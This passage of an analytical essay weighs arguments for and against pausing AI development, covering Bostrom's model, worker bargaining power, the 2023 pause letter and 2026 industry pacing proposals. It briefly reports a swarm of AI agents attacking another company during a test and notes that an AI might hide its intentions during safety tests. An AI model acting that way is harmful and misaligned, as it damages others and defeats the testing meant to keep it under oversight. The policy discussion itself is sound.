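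Bostrom answered similar criticisms in an online discussion of his paper. He described the view that only living people matter as one faction in a "moral parliament", worth studying separately before weighing it against others. He also argued that governments already decide on a narrower basis, since voters care little about people in other countries, let alone people born thousands of years from now. A critic replied that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and much longer for nuclear waste. Bostrom thought governments spent far more on comforts for their present citizens.

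This is a fair defence of studying the view, since philosophers often work out the consequences of positions they don't fully hold. It is a weaker defence of the paper's summary, which compares superintelligence to surgery that might save a dying patient. Many people would refuse the surgery if it also risked killing their children and preventing any later descendants.

Bostrom considers people's concern for their families. An old man may want a later launch for his granddaughter's sake, while she may want an earlier one for his, and Bostrom thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. But they do so only among people already alive, because an unborn great-grandchild cannot want an earlier launch for anyone's sake.

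Even modest concern for later generations changes the result. Another reader adjusted the model so that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make the launch safer for those who come after them. In the example where the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, this delays the launch from eight months to nearly eleven years from now and lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%.

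### Pauses that fail or never end

Bostrom thinks a short pause would be most useful after developers have an AGI but before they release it widely, because they could then test the real system. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists ways in which a pause could do harm:

- If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that they need.
- If it exempts national security, development may move to the armed forces, with less public oversight and a greater danger of coups.
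- If it causes a recession, people may come to see the world as a fight over fixed resources.
- If it holds back AI that could have countered other dangers, people remain exposed to those for longer.

He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to make its AI safer. Nobody has to enforce such a pause, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But the lead may be too short. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that must keep the danger below a fixed level and finish its pause before rivals catch up. In one scenario, the developer would need 35.5 months of safety research but has a lead of only 12 months. The alternative is a pause that governments impose and enforce, which could last long enough but might also last too long.

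In 2023, Matthew Barnett (a supporter of faster AI development, not the Barnett at MIRI) worried that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. He put the chance of this at between 10% and 50%. Governments might ban it outright, keep extending a temporary pause, or set conditions that nobody could meet. Germany's three-month suspension of some of its nuclear power in 2011, for example, became part of a permanent phase-out. Barnett expected an AI pause to continue by default because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI is safe.

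His own examples also include pauses that ended. Scientists soon resumed the genetic engineering experiments they had suspended in 1974, and the American government lifted its 2014 pause on funding research that makes viruses more dangerous. In those cases, though, people could agree on rules for working safely. Such rules are harder to write for an AI that might hide its intentions during tests.

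Bostrom describes another way a pause could last. Suppose the people who decide are always healthy and middle-aged, and would personally do best to wait another twenty years. By the time they are old and want to launch, a new healthy, middle-aged group has replaced them and prefers to wait. Each generation in turn loses out as it grows old. The younger person in the 50% example gains from a five-year wait only if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 23%, and that threshold is well within the range Barnett gave for open-ended restrictions.

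In a newer essay, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) says he would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. He says nearly a billion people who might otherwise have lived would die in those ten years. At 170,000 deaths a day, the total would be closer to 620 million, but his conclusion still follows if every death counts equally, because one percentage point of extinction risk corresponds to about 80 million deaths among the eight billion people alive. A one-year delay would lead to at most 62 million deaths, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about 0.8 points.

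The real loss from that year of delay would be smaller, because even a superintelligence could not prevent every death from its first day. Barnett still favours going faster, because he thinks extinction is very unlikely and a delay would hardly reduce the risk. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely and corrected what went wrong. This is a good reason to expect ordinary faults in AI to become rarer with use, but it gives little reason to expect the same of faults that cause extinction, because nobody would be left to correct them.

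### If work no longer brings bargaining power

But going ahead with AI could hurt the poor by weakening their bargaining power. Rulers with loyal AIs would not need their people's work, as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, and employers might not need it either. If AI can do almost every job better and more cheaply, workers gain little by striking or quitting, and power goes to whoever owns capital, which includes money and the data centres, factories and software it buys.

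Money can't easily buy talent today. Jeff Bezos had billions of dollars when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, but SpaceX still overtook it despite starting with far less money. Exceptional people are rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to work on somebody else's project. An AI system that did research would have none of these drawbacks, because anyone who could pay for the chips could run thousands of copies. Talented outsiders would then be much less likely to beat established companies, and children from poor families would be much less likely to rise through skill.

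Suppose a nurse earns $30,000 a year and has savings of $10,000, while an investor has $10 million, and both get a 5% return. The investor's income is about 16 times the nurse's. If AI takes over nursing and her wages disappear, it becomes 1,000 times hers, whatever the rate of return. A basic income of $60,000 would leave the nurse richer than before. But she would depend on the government for almost all her income, and she could no longer threaten to stop working if the government cut the payments.

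The worry is therefore more about power than about poverty. If American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad, the donated wealth would have to double about 16 times to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. At the growth rates in *AI 2027*, this would take about eleven years.

Poor countries would be even worse off. Governments may give their own citizens an income, but they have little reason to pay foreigners. Rich countries now admit many immigrants because their economies need workers, and that reason would disappear. Most AI capital is in a few countries, so a person's birthplace could matter even more than it does now.

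Voters could prevent some of this by taxing AI companies or giving everyone shares in them. But only about one person in eight lives in a liberal democracy, and most large reductions in inequality followed wars, revolutions, plagues or the collapse of states. This history is discouraging but not conclusive, because sharing wealth costs the rich less when an economy is growing very fast.

On this view, a freeze protects the weak because it keeps their work valuable. It preserves present inequalities, as critics complain, but the transition to AGI would lock in much larger ones. The protection works only if the freeze stops everyone before AI can do most jobs. A halt that exempted whoever carried it out would give little protection, because they could keep automating work and would own all the capital that mattered. A halt also does little for people who have no bargaining power now, such as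 those too ill to work.

The poor therefore do not all have the same interest in waiting, as the table shows for four imaginary people.

| | Need for new medicine | Effect of losing the value of work |
|---|---|---|
| Retired investor, 80, Chicago | Urgent, and likely to get it | Gains as owner of capital |
| Retired farmer, 80, rural Malawi | Urgent, but may not get it | Children may lose the income that supports him |
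| Software investor, 25, London | Can wait | Gains as owner of capital |
| Garment worker, 25, Dhaka | Can wait | Loses wages and the power to strike |

The investor in Chicago would gain the most from a fast launch, and the worker in Dhaka would gain the most from a delay. This doesn't fit well with the claim that a fast launch mainly serves the worst off. The farmer's interest is the hardest to judge, because he needs the medicine most but is the least sure to get it.

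### Facts that would decide between the two worries

The speed at which safety research reduces the danger affects everyone. If a 50% risk fell by half each year instead of by 10%, the best delay would be about two years for the older person in the earlier example and four and a half for the younger. Their best delays would then differ by 2.5 years instead of more than 12. A pause of about three years would be a tolerable compromise, and it would give workers at most a short reprieve.

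Medical progress without AGI would make waiting for AGI much less harmful. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Launching AGI in 50 years would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years would now. One reader complained that Bostrom treats such a breakthrough as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. Existing AI might help to achieve it, so a freeze would be easier to defend to old people if it allowed medical uses.

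The case for hurrying on behalf of the poor would be much stronger if governments had already agreed to supply new treatments everywhere at affordable prices. A record of new drugs reaching Malawi within a year or two of reaching Chicago would be better evidence than such an agreement. Without either, the poor would face the same risk from a launch as everyone else but might not share in the benefits.

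Evidence about work would also help. If wages kept rising while AI did more tasks, because people remained necessary for the rest, workers would keep much of their bargaining power and need a freeze less. If wages fell towards the cost of running an AI, the case for waiting would be stronger, but only if workers gained lasting protection during the pause, such as shares in AI companies or a legal right to an income that no government could easily cancel. Otherwise they would face the same loss later, when they were older and needed the medicine more.

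## The 2026 calls to slow down and the charge that they protect leading companies

When advanced AI arrives depends heavily on the few companies that build it. In 2026 the heads of several of them called for development to slow down, and critics replied that this would protect their companies from competition. Nobody was proposing a pivotal act, but the critics' complaint is the same entrenchment charge, applied to companies instead of countries.

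### The 2023 pause letter

An earlier call raised the opposite suspicion, that a pause would help companies that were behind. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training any AI more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month, and no competitor had a public model as good. The pause would therefore have kept OpenAI from training a more powerful model while others caught up. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, had registered a new AI company earlier that month, so it was easy to suspect that he wanted time to build a competitor.

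That might explain Musk's signature, but most of the early signatories had no AI company to protect. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of them why they had signed. The two MIT students emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. Almost none had much hope that a pause would happen, and one "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. They signed mainly to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public.

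Several signatories said they worried about concentrated power. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought a few companies were close to becoming more powerful than the largest states. The roboticist Alan Winfield objected that companies were making vast amounts of money from publicly funded science. The sample is small and includes only signatories who chose to reply. Their answers show that some people wanted a pause because they feared the leading companies, but they don't show that a pause would have weakened those companies. After a six-month pause, the same companies would still have had the most money and chips, although OpenAI's lead might have been smaller.

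### What companies and their employees asked for in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Favaro and Clark describe how Claude is doing a growing share of the company's AI development, and warn that this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and builds its own successor without human help. Scientific American reports that Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Anthropic asked only for the ability to pause, though Fortune (2026) described it as urging an industry-wide pause. Such a pause would stop the leading companies, including Anthropic, without directly restricting companies far behind them.

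In July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. The tools would be used only if a slowdown became necessary, so the letter would not halt any company's work by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories thought competition prevented any company from slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, so the letter was not purely an employees' initiative.

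Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an August post on X that he would like to use such tools to control the pace of the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up". That is a cap like the one in the four-actor example, except that it would rise over time.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with nearly the same access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei considered this urgent because AI was speeding up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test.

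Amodei says that "pacing does not mean halting". The leading companies would slow down together, so their ranking might not change. He expects coordinated pacing to give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". This is hard to reconcile with his August post, which said that pacing would hurt the leaders' business and help challengers. Both could be true if smaller American companies caught up and Chinese ones did not. Amodei wants to keep the export controls on chips, so for Chinese developers his plan would be closer to a selective halt than to a cap.

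President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Under the terms quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, work with an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee this work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and sets no common auditor or testing method.

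The accord doesn't stop or cap the leading companies, and it places no duties on newcomers. But the signatories agreed to meet and develop common standards, which they think governments might later turn into law. Newcomers would then have to follow rules their largest competitors wrote.

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump had already rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would apply only to companies at the frontier. They would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Regulators could also block a model that passed certain levels of capability without matching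 improvements in safety. This power might limit the leading companies, but Amodei suggested no figures for the levels, so nobody can yet tell how strict the limit would be.

### How the leaders could gain

David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a company uses regulation to shut out its competitors. He thinks Anthropic is using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a similar complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He thinks such rules would let established companies "close the club behind them", and he objects that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who could shut down a model.

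The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* also predicts that new companies will struggle with the cost of compliance. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. That is $200 million a year, about 0.3% of the $65 billion in annual revenue that Kahn reports for Anthropic. The same contract would cost a company with $600 million in revenue a third of that revenue, but this comparison exaggerates the burden because a smaller company would need fewer evaluators and no law requires anyone to spend as much as Anthropic does.

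Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to favour laws that exempt small companies, and cites California's SB 53, which has a $500 million threshold. Such a threshold protects start-ups, but a company that grows large enough to threaten the leaders loses that protection. How much this matters depends on whether the duties increase gradually as the company grows or all begin at once.

Leading companies might also save money by slowing down together. Suppose two companies each spend $30 billion a year on training, mainly to keep up with each other. If both agreed to halve their spending, each would save $15 billion a year without falling behind the other, but their customers would wait longer for better models. Competition law exists partly to stop agreements of this kind. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that it might also stop companies from agreeing to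 pause for safety.

Amodei therefore wants a narrow exemption for some conversations about safety. The American Conservative compares this to a 1930s plan by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, for trade associations that would have kept prices high. The comparison is unfair if the exemption covers only test results and security, but much more apt if companies also agree on how fast to develop their products. A government could reduce the danger by setting the pace itself and limiting companies to supplying evidence.

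Critics also suspect that leading companies want to restrict open-weight models. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* quotes the French technologist Arnaud Bertrand, who summed up Amodei's position as "please, dear legislators, ban my competition". Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on such models, as the programmer Simon Willison notes on his weblog. But a rule can hurt open models without banning them. A company can switch off a model it runs itself if it finds a dangerous flaw, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. A regulator applying the same safety standard to both would therefore have good reason to block more open models.

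Amodei also wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a better one. Distillation is one of the cheaper ways to catch up. Anthropic can reasonably object to competitors copying what it paid to develop, but stopping them would preserve its lead and weaken Amodei's claim that followers would be free to close the gap.

Open models can help with safety too. The American Conservative reports that after the July attack, Hugging Face used an open model to analyse what the agents had done, because Claude's safeguards prevented Claude from helping. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, wants a publicly accessible research project that can compete with the private companies, and argues that technologies become safer when many people can look for mistakes. This is a good argument for wide access to models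 whose mistakes people can survive, but it is less convincing for a model that could cause a catastrophe the first time somebody misused it.

The timing of the calls adds to the suspicion that they protect leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he asked everyone to slow down. The AI researcher Gary Marcus had already dismissed the June call as talk about "an option they don't actually plan to take", according to Outlook Business. Alberto reports that China's *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

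Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. A critic can point out that Anthropic was behind OpenAI at the time, and that he came to favour slowing down once his company was ahead. But if a cap helps companies that are behind, as he claims, Anthropic would have gained from a pause in 2023 and would lose from a slowdown now. His record is therefore consistent with both his own explanation and the critic's.

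Whatever his motives, the choice of evaluators matters. Karpf does not trust the industry to restrain itself. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he writes that bank supervisors, whom Amodei uses as a model, are effective because governments can impose serious penalties. An evaluator whom a company invites in lacks that power. The company would have less control over the result if a public agency chose the evaluators and could act on their reports. Amodei's November proposals do include powers for regulators to block models.

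### Why the leaders might pay first

Amodei argues that AI tends to concentrate power even without regulation, because the best models need a lot of computing power. Open models only partly offset this, since people with more chips can do more with them. On this view, an unregulated market would also favour incumbents, and critics should compare his rules with that market, not with one full of small competitors. Kahn defends regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite strict food rules. The example shows only that regulation and competition can coexist, because restaurants don't need billions of dollars' worth of chips.

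Whether followers could catch up depends on the details of the rules. Suppose a new generation of frontier models normally takes six months to develop, and a 75-day waiting period delays each generation by the full 75 days. A follower that did not have to wait would gain two and a half months per generation. It could close a gap of seven months, the average lag of Chinese models, after three generations, or a little over two years.

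The real gain would probably be smaller. The leaders' staff and older models could keep working on the next system during the wait, and followers short of chips might not keep up even with a slower leader. Once followers reached the frontier, the same waiting period would apply to them. A cap would help followers catch up but make it harder for them to overtake, and the old leaders would still have more customers, money and chips.

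A more radical proposal, which Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog, would bar only the company with the best model from using it for work on frontier AI. Everyone else could use it for that work. This would spread capability much faster than Amodei's plan, but it would do more to prevent a monopoly than to slow AI down. The proposal's author is wrong to think that the frontier would stop moving, because a competitor could use the leader's model to build a better one and become the leader. The next competitor could then use that model to do the same.

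### The companies' own pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their own work in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and Kahn reported in mid-August that some of its largest training runs were still on hold. In early September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced model yet. Two weeks is too short for a smaller company to raise money, get chips and train a competing model, so we can't learn from this pause whether pausing lets smaller companies catch up.

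Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh (2026) reports in his newsletter *AI* that the company also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, compared with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that it could last longer if the company's safety measures weren't ready.

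Anthropic's customers saw no gap in new products. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it first sold shares to the public. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has paused further general releases until it can detect misuse better. If the pause lasts, it could cost the company more than the training delay.

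Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last ranked first on an index of AI coding agents. These releases show that a company that slows down alone has strong competitors who may not follow. They do not show that Anthropic's delay let Google overtake it, because Google had finished the models before Anthropic announced the delay. Anthropic was only about to begin training the delayed model, so any effect on its position should appear in 2027 at the earliest.

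Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over another American company, but only 12–23% of the lead over Chinese companies. A small start-up might be years behind, so the companies most likely to gain from Anthropic's restraint are OpenAI and Google, which are also incumbents. The delay does set Anthropic back, as defenders of the calls claim, but it does little to open the market to newcomers.

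Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November essay, which suggests that investors were not alarmed. This is weak evidence, because the company had been public for only about a week and its share price was already volatile.

The companies have also given up less under their other promises than they might have. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes letting in outside evaluators, but argues that companies have not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that audits would restrain a company that wanted only to satisfy the wording of a law. Unlike most of the critics above, he thinks Amodei's proposals would require too little of the leading companies.

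Restrictions on a leading company can also harm people who depend on it. In June the US government temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* reports that the company could comply only by disabling its most capable models for everyone. Kahn reports that the British government later began to assess how losing access to such models would hurt the country. British companies had no say in the American decision, and a longer restriction could have hurt them more than Anthropic's competitors.

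### A moratorium on data centres

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in 2026. It would slow AI by limiting data center construction instead of training. Politicians in at least twelve states have made similar proposals, according to Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. Supporters worry about energy use, carbon emissions and lost jobs, and many want to prevent wealth from becoming more concentrated.

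Jacobin, a socialist magazine, objects that a moratorium would probably concentrate wealth further. This could happen if existing data centres became scarcer and more valuable, allowing their owners to charge higher rents. A company without its own data centre would have to pay those rents to competitors or do without. The next table uses invented figures for three companies' data centres, in megawatts of electrical power.

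| | Now, and under a moratorium | If all build moderately | If the leader builds much faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1,000 (77%) | 2,000 (65%) | 5,000 (82%) |
| Challenger | 300 (23%) | 900 (29%) | 900 (15%) |
| Newcomer | 0 | 200 (6%) | 200 (3%) |

The moratorium leaves the leader with a larger share than it would have if everyone built moderately, but a smaller share than it would have in a boom where it built much faster than the others. The objection is therefore strongest if smaller companies would otherwise have expanded quickly. The newcomer is worse off under the moratorium than in either case, because it can't build at all.

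Supporters can answer that a moratorium would affect more than each company's share of data centres. Axios reports that around 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI. A moratorium could lower those expectations and, with them, the value of AI companies' shares, which are mostly owned by wealthy people. It could also slow the decline in workers' bargaining power and spare households near data centres some of the cost of new power lines. A better-designed moratorium might require the owners of existing data centres to rent part of their capacity to universities and small companies at a regulated price.

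The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, so an American moratorium on data centre construction would narrow the gap between countries if others kept building, even if it helped the largest companies within the United States. But much of the construction might move abroad. If an American company built a data centre in Brazil instead of Ohio, it would use Brazilian land and electricity, but the company would still own the chips and decide who could use them.
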